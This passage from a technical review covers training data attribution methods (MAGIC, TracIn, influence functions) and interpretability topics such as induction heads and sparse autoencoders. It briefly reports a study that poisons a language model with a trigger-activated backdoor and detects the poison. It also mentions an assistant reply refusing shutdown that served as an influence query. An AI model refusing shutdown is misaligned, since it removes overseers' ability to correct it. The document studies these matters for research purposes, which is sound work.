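A more serious limitation for tracing capabilities is that the subsets are random. Removing a random 1% of a corpus removes only about 1% of its repeated sequences, so the model can still learn to copy from the other 99%. A method could score almost perfectly on this test and still fail to predict what happens when every repeat is removed.

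### Differentiating through the whole training run

*MAGIC*, the most accurate method on this test, drops the assumptions about convergence, the minimum and the order of the data. It treats the training run as one long calculation that starts with the weights on the training examples and ends with the query's loss, then computes the derivative of that loss with respect to each example's weight.

The method goes through the training run backwards, starting with the gradient of the query's loss at the final parameters. At each earlier step, it reloads the model and the batch of examples, calculates how the weight of each example in the batch affected the final loss through that step, and carries the gradient back through the update. An example's influence is the sum of its contributions over all the steps. The method doesn't need to invert a Hessian, and its calculation includes the actual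 optimiser, learning rates and data order.

*MAGIC* predicted the effects of retraining far better than earlier methods. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs, it reached an LDS of 0.96 when predicting the effect of removing a random 1% of the data, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model of about two billion parameters that was fine-tuned to follow instructions, it reached 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. Bae and colleagues' results make it less surprising that EK-FAC failed, because EK-FAC approximates the proximal Bregman response rather than retraining.

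In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) tested *MAGIC* again, with 300 retrained models for each removal fraction. On CIFAR-10, it scored 0.91 when 1% of the data was removed and 0.78 when 5% was removed. One would expect a derivative to predict less well as more data is removed. When they fine-tuned a 92-million-parameter language model on 2,048 passages from children's stories, the score was above 0.99 for both fractions.

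The drawback is that each query requires its own backward pass through training, which takes three to five times as much computation as the training run itself. Chen and colleagues reduce this by using a single backward pass for a weighted combination of many queries, which works because differentiation is linear. With 50 passes for 500 queries, their method had an LDS of 0.34 on CIFAR-10 and 0.39 on the stories when 1% of the data was missing. That was more accurate than the other low-compute methods they tried but much less accurate than a separate pass for every query.

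*MAGIC* also needs training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the weights changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth. One workaround is to start the analysis after a few hundred training steps, but then the scores leave out whatever the model learned in those steps. The language-model results all concern fine-tuning, so they don't cover what models learn during pretraining, such as how to copy repeated sequences.

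### Randomness between runs

*MAGIC* tests its predictions on retrained models with the same starting parameters and data order as the original, so nothing varies except the data weights. If the new runs used fresh randomness, no method could predict them perfectly. For a given dataset,

average squared error = (prediction − average outcome)² + variance of outcomes across runs

A better attribution method can reduce the first term but not the second. Suppose a query's loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and removing a document raises the average loss by 0.01. Detecting this rise at two standard errors would take about 800 runs with the document and 800 without it.

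To predict the average effect, one can calculate *MAGIC* scores for several random seeds and average the predictions. A prediction of the average generally can't be turned into a prediction for one particular model, because a method that predicts average behaviour perfectly may still be wrong about that model.

### Errors along the training trajectory

TracIn also follows the training run, but it ignores what later training does to the effect of each step. A method called SGD-influence includes the later steps. If example m was in the batch at step s, then

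change in final query loss from omitting it ≈ η × ∇(query loss) · (I − ηH) ... (I − ηH) ∇ℓₘ

Each later training step multiplies the change by (I − ηH), where I is the identity matrix and H is recalculated at every step. In a direction with curvature h, this multiplies the change by 1 − ηh. If ηh stays at 0.01, less than 1% of the original change remains after 500 more steps. An example from early in training can therefore have a large immediate effect but almost no lasting one.

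In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for the sources of error in this approach. The largest they could correct was a mismatch between optimisers. The formula describes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales the step for each parameter. They derived a version for AdamW. For GPT-2, which they trained further on Wikipedia text, this raised the Spearman correlation with retraining from 0.48 to 0.84 at the lowest learning rate they tried. For Llama 3.2-1B, it rose from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest rate and from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest.

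Most of the remaining error came from the linear approximation. This error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps left in the run, since each later step can add to it. This is discouraging for research on the origins of copying, because the ordinary model that Şahin and colleagues trained could already copy well by step 5,000. Much of the relevant data therefore came early, with many training steps still to follow.

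Deng and colleagues checked their scores by leaving an example out of one training step and keeping everything else the same. In a run that uses each example only once, this is equivalent to removing the example from the dataset. In a run that makes several passes through the data, the test is narrower because the model still trains on the example in the other passes.

### When exact scores disagree

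Two influence rankings can disagree even if both are exactly right. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that an influence score depends on three choices: which behaviour to measure, what change to make to the example, and how the model responds to that change. They tested these choices on a regularised logistic regression model, which has a single minimum and is simple enough for them to calculate the true effects.

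The ranking of training examples could change depending on how an example's weight was changed, how the model was updated, and what was measured on the query. Removing an example and giving it more weight produced different rankings. The ranking from a single gradient step was almost unrelated to the ranking from fully re-optimising the model after a tiny change in weight. Replacing the query's loss with the logit of the correct answer, the model's raw score before conversion to a probability, also changed the ranking considerably.

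The choice of target quantity affected how many poisoned training examples TracIn ranked highly in a language model. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, on science questions. Some of the training examples were poisoned to teach it to give a wrong answer when a trigger appeared in a particular context. When the target was the loss on the whole response, 57% of the examples in TracIn's top 5% were poisoned. When the target was the logit of the answer token, 95% were. The response also contained an explanation, so averaging the loss over all its tokens diluted the signal from the answer.

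Removing the top 10% of examples in the better ranking and retraining lowered the attack's success rate from 81% to about 5%. This is good evidence that TracIn found data responsible for the behaviour. The task was favourable, though, because the researchers had planted a distinct group of examples with a shared purpose. No target was best in every case. When the researchers searched for mislabelled photographs, switching the target from the loss to the logit helped TracIn but made an influence function less accurate.

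Many of the attribution methods used on language models disagree with each other. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven models and five tasks. The methods used gradients, the model's internal activations, text embeddings from a separate model, or shared words. Rankings from gradients and from embeddings were almost uncorrelated. Even scores from raw gradients and from Hessian-adjusted gradients had negligible rank correlation on average.

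A second test gave a more favourable result for methods in the same family. Schoenegger and Roth checked whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75%, compared with 50% by chance, only when both methods came from the same family. The test fits a separate weight for each query, and the weight can be negative, so a reversed ranking also counts as predictable.

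Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain any models with selected data removed, so their results can't show which method is most accurate. They do show that replacing a gradient method with a similarity search, which takes less compute, can change the answer completely. Someone who reports a list of influential documents should therefore say which target quantity and kind of training change the list refers to.

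### Attribution decay

Choosing the right counterfactual doesn't help much if removing any one example changes almost nothing. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, studied this problem in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. They removed one unit of training data (one image, all the images of one person, or all the works of one artist), generated an image again with the same random noise, and measured how much it had changed. Their main measure, the counterfactual radius, is the largest change that removing any single unit can cause.

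Retraining for every removal would have taken too much compute, so Dai and Gifford built models whose training data they could remove afterwards. They trained several diffusion models on overlapping parts of the data and averaged their predictions. They assigned each unit of data to a different combination of models, using the same number of models each time. To remove a unit, they switched off every model trained on it. Because the combinations were all different and the same size, every other unit still had at least one active model trained on it. Twelve models, with six assigned to each unit, would be enough for 924 units.

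They trained 24 of these ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images. The average counterfactual radius fell as the training set grew, whether they compared the generated images pixel by pixel or by content. The decline also appeared when a unit was a whole person or a whole artist, although only two of the ensembles used artists as units. In an ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks, one generated landscape most closely resembled a painting by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's work left the image largely unchanged.

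The radius fell as the dataset grew even when Dai and Gifford divided the data into 96 units at every size, so that each removal took away the same proportion. The decline therefore can't be explained just by a single image being a smaller share of a larger dataset. They also trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models to confirm the decline by retraining, but only for training sets of 256 and 1,024 images. The evidence for larger sets depends on the ensembles, and applying it to commercial models, some of which train on around a billion images, is an extrapolation.

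Dai and Gifford suspect that attribution decay occurs because many images teach the model the same features, so the rest can make up for any one that is missing. If so, the decay should also occur in other kinds of model. There are exceptions, since even very large diffusion models occasionally reproduce a training image almost exactly.

High LDS values are compatible with attribution decay. On a large dataset, an LDS test removes hundreds of examples or more at once and measures whether the predicted changes are in the right order, however small they are. Dai and Gifford similarly note that researchers typically evaluate attribution methods by removing large amounts of influential data.

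### Whether a zero effect means the example taught nothing

A leave-one-out effect near zero shows that the example was unnecessary given all the others. It may be irrelevant, or the model may have been able to learn the same thing from other examples.

In the earlier case of 100 identical examples, the leave-one-out effects add up to only about a hundredth of the change that the examples produce together. The Shapley value, from game theory, instead averages the change from adding an example over every order in which the examples could be added. By symmetry, each copy gets an equal share, and the shares add up to the whole change.

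The leave-one-out effect is the right measure for predicting what deleting a single document would do, while the Shapley value is a way to share credit. Dai and Gifford use the leave-one-out idea when they describe an image with a small counterfactual radius as causally independent of any single unit of training data. They note that a developer accused of copyright infringement might use this unattributability to dispute that the model had access to a particular work. But the image still depends on the training set as a whole, and an artist whose work was redundant may have contributed as much as the others whose work taught the model the same thing.

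Removing a whole group of similar examples can show whether they were redundant or irrelevant. The behaviour should survive if they were irrelevant, but weaken once too few substitutes remain if they were redundant. Şahin and colleagues did something close to this when they left out the loss on repeated pairs, and the model became much worse at copying. They could choose which positions to leave out because they already had a precise description of the behaviour. They probably could not have worked out which positions belonged together from a ranking of individual documents, each with an effect near zero.

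## What influence studies have found in language models

An influence ranking lists documents, and researchers still have to work out what the top ones have in common. Many then use this to infer how the model generalises. For example, if the documents that most help a model answer an arithmetic question contain the answer, the model may have memorised it, but if they contain other calculations of the same kind, it may have learned a method.

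### More abstract influences in larger models

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to apply this reasoning to four language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. They took many of their queries from conversations with an AI assistant and looked for the pretraining passages that most increased the probability of the assistant's replies. All four models had only been pretrained, and they were smaller than the model that wrote the replies. The results therefore concern what pretraining makes a model likely to say and don't explain why the finished assistant gave a particular answer.

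In one query, a user asks the assistant to consent to being shut down, and it refuses. For the smallest model, the most influential training passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but were otherwise unrelated, including one about bishops in colonial America. For the largest model, the most influential passage was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay, and another described a man close to death in a desert. A word problem about selling clips showed the same pattern. The smallest model's top passages included one about a legal dispute over the clips that held up an elevator, while the largest model's included worked solutions to other maths problems.

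The results of a translation test are harder to explain by shared words. Grosse and colleagues took the ten English passages that had the strongest positive influence on each of two English queries, then translated the queries into Korean and Turkish. The English passages had almost no influence on the translated queries in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size.

The individual passages are weaker evidence, because the researchers chose which ones to show. They also left out passages whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. They didn't know whether those scores were errors or real effects. Leaving the passages out made the results look more sensible, but the researchers used the same filter for every model, so it probably doesn't explain the difference between small and large ones.

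No single passage accounted for much of a typical reply. Adding another copy of a passage rarely raised the log-probability of the whole reply by more than 0.1, which is an increase of about 10% in its probability. But for all six famous quotations that Grosse and colleagues tested, the most influential passages contained the quotation itself. This suggests that the method can detect word-for-word memorisation, and that most of the assistant's replies were not memorised in this way.

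### Sensitivity to word order

For the query "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the most influential training passages all mentioned the office before the name. Grosse and colleagues tested whether the order mattered by writing passages about an invented president, Zorald Pfaff of the Republic of Astrobia. Passages that gave the office before the name had a consistently strong influence, even when reworded. "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" had much less influence, and deleting the office from that sentence made no difference, so the remaining influence apparently came from the name alone.

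Translation showed a similar effect. One passage of English sentences, each followed by its Mandarin translation, raised the log-probability of another English-to-Mandarin translation by 0.116. When the Mandarin came first, the increase was 0.030, close to the 0.020 from the Mandarin text alone.

Grosse and colleagues suggested a mechanism. A transformer processes words it has already read from its lower layers upwards, but it must form a detailed prediction of the next word in its upper layers. Training on a passage that begins with Pfaff's name would therefore change how the lower layers represent the name, which does little to help the upper layers predict it. This plausible hypothesis about the model's internal structure comes entirely from data attribution. However, the experiment measured influence scores and did not train a model on the reversed sentences, and the researchers note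 that a model might still learn to use a fact in both directions through changes that the scores miss.

### Procedures and facts

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) compared the documents that influence reasoning with those that influence factual recall. The researchers used EK-FAC to rank 5 million pretraining documents by influence for two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple maths questions. The maths questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line between two points, or linear equations.

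The 500 most helpful documents contained the answer to 55% of factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one, whose questions were more obscure. For maths questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. The top documents for maths questions tended to contain similar calculations with different numbers, or the general method. A document showing how to calculate a slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one.

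Documents also tended to have similar scores for different questions of the same mathematical type, but not for most pairs of factual questions. When Ruis and colleagues used control questions that resembled the maths questions but required no reasoning, the correlation mostly disappeared. They concluded that the models had learned procedures they could apply to new numbers and were not retrieving stored answers.

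Ruis and colleagues also discuss the possibility that the models relied on rare documents missing from their sample, since the 5 million documents were only part of the pretraining data. They think this unlikely, partly because the sample did contain some of the answers. In a random part of it, they found individual steps of the working for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, in documents that had not ranked in the top 500. For slopes and equations, though, they found only three such steps, so the absence of answers from the top of those rankings is weaker evidence about how the models reached their answers.

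Facts are useful for testing attribution because a passage either states a fact or doesn't. Chang and colleagues studied this in 2025 with TrackStar, which compares compressed gradients after adjusting them for curvature. According to *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), they found that BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact. BM25 is a standard search formula that scores documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites the same work for the finding that highly influential passages may not state the fact at all. Either the scores are wrong, or a model's answer depends heavily on text that doesn't state the fact.

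### From influential documents to a mechanism

The argument from a ranked list to a mechanism has three steps:

1. The top documents caused the behaviour, in the sense that a model trained without them would show less of it.
2. The documents mattered because of the property that the researcher noticed in them, and not because of something else they share with the query.
3. The model produces the behaviour through a computation that uses this property.

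Most of the early evidence came from reading the top-ranked documents, but reading them cannot establish any of these claims. Ruis and colleagues removed influential documents from a fine-tuning dataset and retrained the model, and accuracy fell more than when they removed random documents. They did not run this test on the pretraining documents on which their conclusions depend.

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reported that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blamed errors in approximating the Hessian and uncertain convergence during fine-tuning. More fundamentally, they argued that a change in a model's parameters need not produce a corresponding change in its behaviour.

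### Retraining without the influential sentences

Dai and colleagues carried out the most thorough retraining test, which covered 15 grammatical phenomena in small transformers with 67 million parameters, trained on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. Each test item was a pair of sentences differing in one grammatical detail, such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the same sentence ending in "herself". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

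Accuracy on a pair is either 0 or 1, so it has no useful gradient. Dai and colleagues replaced it with a smooth target quantity. If m is the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one, then

loss on the pair = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

The gradient gives each pair a weight of 1/(1 + eᵐ). If the model has no preference between the two sentences, m is 0 and the weight is 0.5. If the grammatical sentence is 20 times as probable as the other, m is about 3 and the weight is 0.05. The scores therefore give more weight to training sentences that could strengthen weak preferences.

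For each phenomenon, they used hand-written rules to exclude training sentences that contained the construction itself. They called the 60,000 most helpful remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, the indirect evidence. Then they removed these sentences and retrained from the same starting parameters, with the rest of the data in the same order. For comparison, they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency, or the 60,000 that BM25 ranked highest. With five sets of starting parameters and several groups of sentences to remove for each phenomenon, this took 270 training runs.

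Removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy on new sentence pairs more than removing random sentences did, for every phenomenon and every starting point. The difference ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the indirect evidence also lowered accuracy more than removing the BM25 sentences did.

The effect was fairly specific to each phenomenon. Removing a phenomenon's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, compared with a median of 0.3 points for removing another phenomenon's evidence.

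This is strong evidence that influence scores can identify text that matters for a behaviour, even though they poorly predict the results of retraining for single examples. Removing 60,000 related sentences together eliminates much of the redundancy that hides the effect of any one sentence. Dai and colleagues also measured accuracy directly, which answers the objection, at least for these models, that parameter changes may not affect behaviour. They did not test whether the scores predicted the size of each drop in accuracy.

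The largest drops tended to occur for phenomena that the original models had barely learned. For one, they chose the grammatical sentence only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases, removing data may only shift preferences about the test's sentence templates. The indirect evidence may also include some sentences with the construction, since they did not check by hand how many their rules had missed.

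### A map of 576 categories

Retraining larger models takes far too much computation, so *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) used unlearning instead. The study examined OLMo3-7B, a model with seven billion parameters and a public training corpus. The researchers considered scores for single documents too noisy to interpret, so they averaged them over 576 categories, each pairing one of 24 topics with one of 24 formats. They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each category, 5.7 million in all.

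Researchers measured how different categories of training data influenced a model on four multiple-choice benchmarks, which test social reasoning, science reasoning, social-science knowledge and science knowledge. The social reasoning benchmark, SocialIQA, asks about everyday situations involving people. Its pattern of influence across the categories was unlike the others, with correlations of at most 0.22, while the other three patterns had correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 with one another. The influence came from literature, social life and customer support for SocialIQA, and mainly from documentation and technical writing for the other benchmarks.

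The most helpful category for SocialIQA was customer support text about literature, which was 16 standard deviations more helpful than the average category. For social-science knowledge, the same category was 7.3 standard deviations more harmful than average. The study's project page, *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), describes these documents as short and full of dialogue, with many first- and second-person pronouns. They might teach a model about people's intentions, or their style might just resemble that of SocialIQA's questions.

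The sample has about the same number of documents from each category, so the map shows average influence per document. In the real corpus, the largest category is more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest. If influences added up, a category whose documents were ten times as helpful on average as another's, but 1,000 times as rare, would contribute a hundredth as much in total. Ai2, the institute that released OLMo, also warns in *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack to trace* (2026) against treating the results as a recipe, for example by adding literature to improve social reasoning.

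To test the scores, Matlin and colleagues adjusted the finished model so that it became worse at predicting chosen documents, while trying to preserve its general abilities. Within each of the 24 topics, they compared unlearning the most influential documents with unlearning random ones. They did this three times per topic, which gave 72 comparisons for each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Median extra loss of accuracy, in percentage points | 95% interval |
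|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA (social reasoning) | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU STEM (science knowledge) | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences (social-science knowledge) | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge (science reasoning) | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

Only the result for SocialIQA clearly supports the scores. For science reasoning, unlearning the influential documents did slightly less damage than unlearning random ones.

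Even for SocialIQA, this comparison shows only that the scores could pick out important documents within a topic. It does not test the map itself, because it does not show that documents from a high-scoring category matter more than documents from a low-scoring one. Unlearning also starts from the finished model, as the proximal Bregman response does. It can show that the model's present abilities depend on certain text, but a model never trained on that text might have learned the same abilities from something else.

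### Do the scores follow surface similarity?

Even if the top documents did cause a behaviour, a researcher may be wrong about why. A document about slopes also contains equations, coordinates and the word "slope", and any of these could explain its score.

Sindlinger and colleagues designed a controlled test of this. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that had a chosen property, such as a grammatical construction. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, since the missing sentences must have mattered for these. Then they checked how many of the ten most influential sentences for each item had the property.

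One study trained models similar to GPT-2 on up to 5.6 billion tokens and ranked sentences by how much more they helped the correct version of a test item than an incorrect one. For sentences such as "There are few cars" (not "There are all cars"), up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the property being tested. For reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", the best influence method reached only 30%, while BM25 reached 100%. For facts, the best figure was 35% in one corpus and 26% in another.

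How BM25 compares with influence methods depends heavily on the property tested. BM25 scored perfectly on reflexives because words such as "himself" and "herself" mark them, and a search for the word that distinguishes the correct sentence finds them almost automatically. On the other three constructions, it did worse than the best influence method on two and about equally well on the third. It also did worse on facts, mainly because of how the sentences were ranked. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so BM25 was searching for sentences about France in general. It did much better when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by the correct statement alone.

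Many of the sentences that lacked the property were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but the pronoun has to agree with "boy" just as "himself" would. This sentence counts as a mistake under the strict test, but it might well help a model learn reflexives.

The results for facts are harder to interpret. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names in a fact, such as Paris but not France, and 19% mentioned both. This was partly an artefact of the method, which scales every gradient to the same length and so favours very short sentences. Of the top sentences, 22% had no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

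Text that links the two names in a fact may matter less than one would expect. Sindlinger and colleagues removed sentences that mentioned both names and, for less common names, also removed sentences that mentioned only one. On facts with enough support in the Wikipedia corpus, accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The filters may have missed some sentences, and a model can guess some answers from other patterns in the data. Still, an influence ranking with few statements of a fact near the top isn't necessarily wrong.

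The best reply to the surface-similarity objection comes from Dai and colleagues' retraining. Removing the sentences chosen by BM25, which scores word overlap, did less damage than removing the influential ones. The damage should have been equal if influence scores only counted shared words. The influential sentences shared only slightly more words with the test items than random sentences did, with average BM25 scores 1.15 to 1.33 times as high.

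They had more in common grammatically. Each rule for identifying a construction has several conditions, and Dai and colleagues counted how many of the structural conditions a sentence met. For the 11 phenomena where this count varied, the influential sentences met these conditions at 1.3 to 62 times the rate of random sentences, with a median of 4.7. For example, one influential sentence for the pair about adults who left Victoria was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." It has a reflexive and a plural subject but lacks the relative clause.

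Measuring influence on the contrast between the correct and incorrect sentences in each pair probably helped. The two sentences share nearly all their words, so much of the influence of those words should cancel out. Grosse and colleagues calculated influence on the loss for a single reply, which allows no such cancellation. Sindlinger and colleagues found that, without the incorrect sentence as a contrast, their methods could not reliably find the relevant sentences for reflexives or for words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation.

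A high score for superficially similar text can also be accurate. If a small model predicts "clips" because it has often seen the word, then a legal document about elevator clips should rank near the top of its list of influential documents. Readers can't tell from the list alone whether the score is accurate, but retraining the model without that document and others like it could show this.

### What the computation might be

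Even if removing documents about slopes made a model worse at calculating slopes, and nothing else about the documents explained the effect, this would not show which method the model used. Ruis and colleagues used influence scores that covered the whole answer, including the written working. A document containing the formula (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁) would make that formula more probable in the working, however the model then got the right number. The control questions may not rule this out, since answers that require no reasoning presumably contain no such working.

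Ruis and colleagues also treated the attention parameters as fixed, so their scores can't show whether training on these documents changed the attention heads that carry numbers from the question into the calculation.

When Grosse and colleagues counted only influence through the middle third of the layers, the highest-scoring passages were usually related to the query by theme. When they counted only the upper or lower third, the highest-scoring passages tended to share the query's words. This suggests where in the network a passage would change the parameters that matter for a query, but it doesn't show what those layers compute.

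In the grammar results, phenomena from the same grammatical category shared 11.7% of their indirect evidence on average, compared with 5.8% for phenomena from different categories. Removing the evidence for one phenomenon lowered accuracy by an average of 2.2 points on others in its category, compared with 0.4 points on the rest. The model may use the same components for related phenomena, or the same sentences may train separate components. In "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", both the verb and the reflexive have to be plural, and a model could learn the two rules from that sentence with different attention heads. Finding out whether it uses the same heads for both would require disabling the heads that matter for one rule and testing the model on the other.

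## How behaviour is explained by internal structure

A structural explanation identifies parts of the network, describes the information they carry, and predicts how altering those parts will change the model's behaviour.

A component is a part of the network chosen for study. It can be as large as a whole feed-forward block or as small as a neuron, which is one of the intermediate numbers the block computes. A feature is a direction in the model's activations (the vectors it computes while processing a text) that represents something recognisable, such as the colour blue. Barez and colleagues also require a feature to have a causal role, so strengthening or suppressing the feature for blue should change what the model writes about blue things.

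A circuit is a set of components whose joint computation produces a behaviour. Researchers usually draw it as a diagram in which each edge shows that one component takes another's output as input. The nodes can also be features instead of components. A circuit is necessary if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if it produces the behaviour while the rest of the model is switched off or overwritten. According to Barez and colleagues, few circuits are small, necessary and sufficient at once, and a typical circuit explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour.

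### What counts as mechanistic analysis

Barez and colleagues set two criteria for mechanistic analysis in their review of the field. It must examine the model's internals, such as its activations, components or learned parameters, not only its inputs and outputs. It must also support causal claims by intervening on those internals. Suppose a researcher trains a simple classifier to read the grammatical number of a noun from the model's activations. If the classifier works, the activations contain the information, but the model may never use it. The analysis becomes mechanistic when the researcher alters the activations along the direction the classifier found and the model's behaviour changes.

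Barez and colleagues hold that training data attribution fails these criteria because many of its methods work from gradients or text searches instead of intermediate representations. Text searches clearly fail. Influence functions are a less obvious case because they use gradients with respect to the parameters, but they consider a change to the training data, not to the model's internals. The usual influence score is also a single number per document that combines the effects of all the layers, so it gives no information about any particular part of the network.

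The review also covers data attribution, partly because researchers increasingly combine it with analysis of a model's internals. They use the internals to form a hypothesis about where a behaviour came from, then test it with data attribution or a corpus search.

### The induction circuit, token by token

Suppose a model has read the five tokens "red box blue cup red". The induction pattern makes "box" the natural continuation. In the simplest models that can do this, which have two layers of attention heads and no feed-forward blocks, the computation has three steps:

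1. **Record the previous token.** A head in the first layer, called a previous-token head, attends from each position to the one before it and adds information about that earlier token. The vector at position 2 now represents both "box" and the fact that "red" came just before.
2. **Find the match.** At position 5, an induction head in the second layer forms a query from "red" and compares it with a key from each position. The key at position 2 matches because it contains the information that "red" came before.
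3. **Copy what followed.** The induction head brings information about "box" from position 2 to position 5, which raises the model's score for "box" as the next token.

The comparison in the second step is a dot product between the query and each key. The head then converts these match scores into attention weights:

weight on position s = exp(score of s) / sum of exp(score) over all positions

If position 2 has a score of 4 and the other four positions have a score of 0, the weight on position 2 is 54.6/58.6, or about 0.93. Nearly all of what the head copies then comes from "box".

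The first step is needed because a match score depends only on the vectors at the two positions being compared. Without the previous-token head, the vector at position 2 would represent "box" but not the token before it. This is why ordinary single-layer models can't form induction heads. In their retraining experiment, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to make up for the missing step, blending each position's key with the key from the previous position.

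The explanation also predicts that the model will make mistakes when a repeated pattern changes. Near the start of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice and then before "Potter". Olsson and colleagues found that the model's prediction at the first "Mrs Potter" got worse while induction heads were forming during training, because the model now gave "Dursley" a higher probability.

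### The prefix matching score and ablation

Tracing these steps through the parameters of a large model is difficult, so Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token when it last appeared (prefix matching), and its output must make that token more probable (copying).

*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a formula for the first property. If a sequence of N tokens appears twice in a row, then

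prefix matching score = average attention from position i to position i − N + 1, for i from N + 1 to 2N − 1

The token at position i also appears at position i − N, and the token that followed it there is at position i − N + 1. In "red box cup red box cup", N is 3, so the second "red" should attend to the first "box", and the second "box" to the first "cup". If the head gives these two positions attention weights of 0.9 and 0.7, its score is their average, 0.8.

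A high prefix matching score shows where a head attends but not what it does with the information. Olsson and colleagues describe three heads from a model with 13 billion parameters:

| What the head does in ordinary text | Prefix matching | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Copies repeated text | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Helps with translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Matches abstract patterns | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The translation head attends to the matching word in another language, but its output doesn't always raise the score of the right translation directly. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process this output further. They tested the third head on lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. The head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. An induction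 head can therefore do much more than copy random tokens. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) treats the prefix matching score only as a proxy, because confirming a true induction head requires examining its mechanism.

Ablation tests whether a model's performance depends on its induction heads. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. In small models without feed-forward blocks, almost all of the improvement from having more context depended on induction heads. The evidence was weaker for small models with feed-forward blocks, and the researchers ran no ablations on their largest models.

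The results also depend on how researchers measure the improvement from context. Olsson and colleagues compared the loss on the 500th token with the loss on the 50th. By this measure, removing most of the other heads made the models better at using context, probably because it damaged ordinary prediction and left more for the context to improve.

An ablation also requires a replacement for the removed activity, such as zero, the component's average activity, or its activity on a different input (resampling). The choice can reverse the conclusion, as Yavuz (2026) showed in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, using questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced a small model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activity with their activity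 on other capital questions also changed almost nothing. Their activity was nearly the same for every question, so the model seemed to depend on a constant signal unrelated to any particular city, which the comparison with random neurons alone would not have revealed.

### Features and attribution graphs

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a model uses nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than its activations have dimensions. Barez and colleagues point out that this is still a hypothesis for large language models.

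Sparse autoencoders are a common way to look for these features. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that researchers train to rebuild an activation vector h from a long list of directions φ, using only a few of them at a time:

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + ..., with most of the α values equal to zero

To work out what a feature represents, researchers look at the texts on which its α is large. They can then change α and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

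One way to test a sparse autoencoder is to put the vectors it rebuilds back into the model. Suppose the model's loss is normally 2.0, rises to 6.0 when the activations are ablated, and is 2.4 with the rebuilt vectors. The autoencoder has then recovered 3.6/4.0, or 90%, of the lost performance. A high figure doesn't establish that each feature is meaningful. Barez and colleagues warn that many features may have no causal role, and they list instability across random seeds as a known problem.

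Attribution graphs show how features combine to produce a model's answer to one prompt. Barez and colleagues explain the version that Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. It uses a cross-layer transcoder, which approximates the model's feed-forward blocks with sparse features. Each feature reads from the shared channel at one layer and can write to it at that layer and all later ones. The strength of an edge from feature s to feature t is

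edge strength = activation of s × sum over layers of (reading direction of t) · J (writing direction of s)

Here J is a matrix that describes how a small change at the point where s writes would alter the vector that t reads. Researchers then prune the graph because the full graph can have too many nodes and edges to follow.

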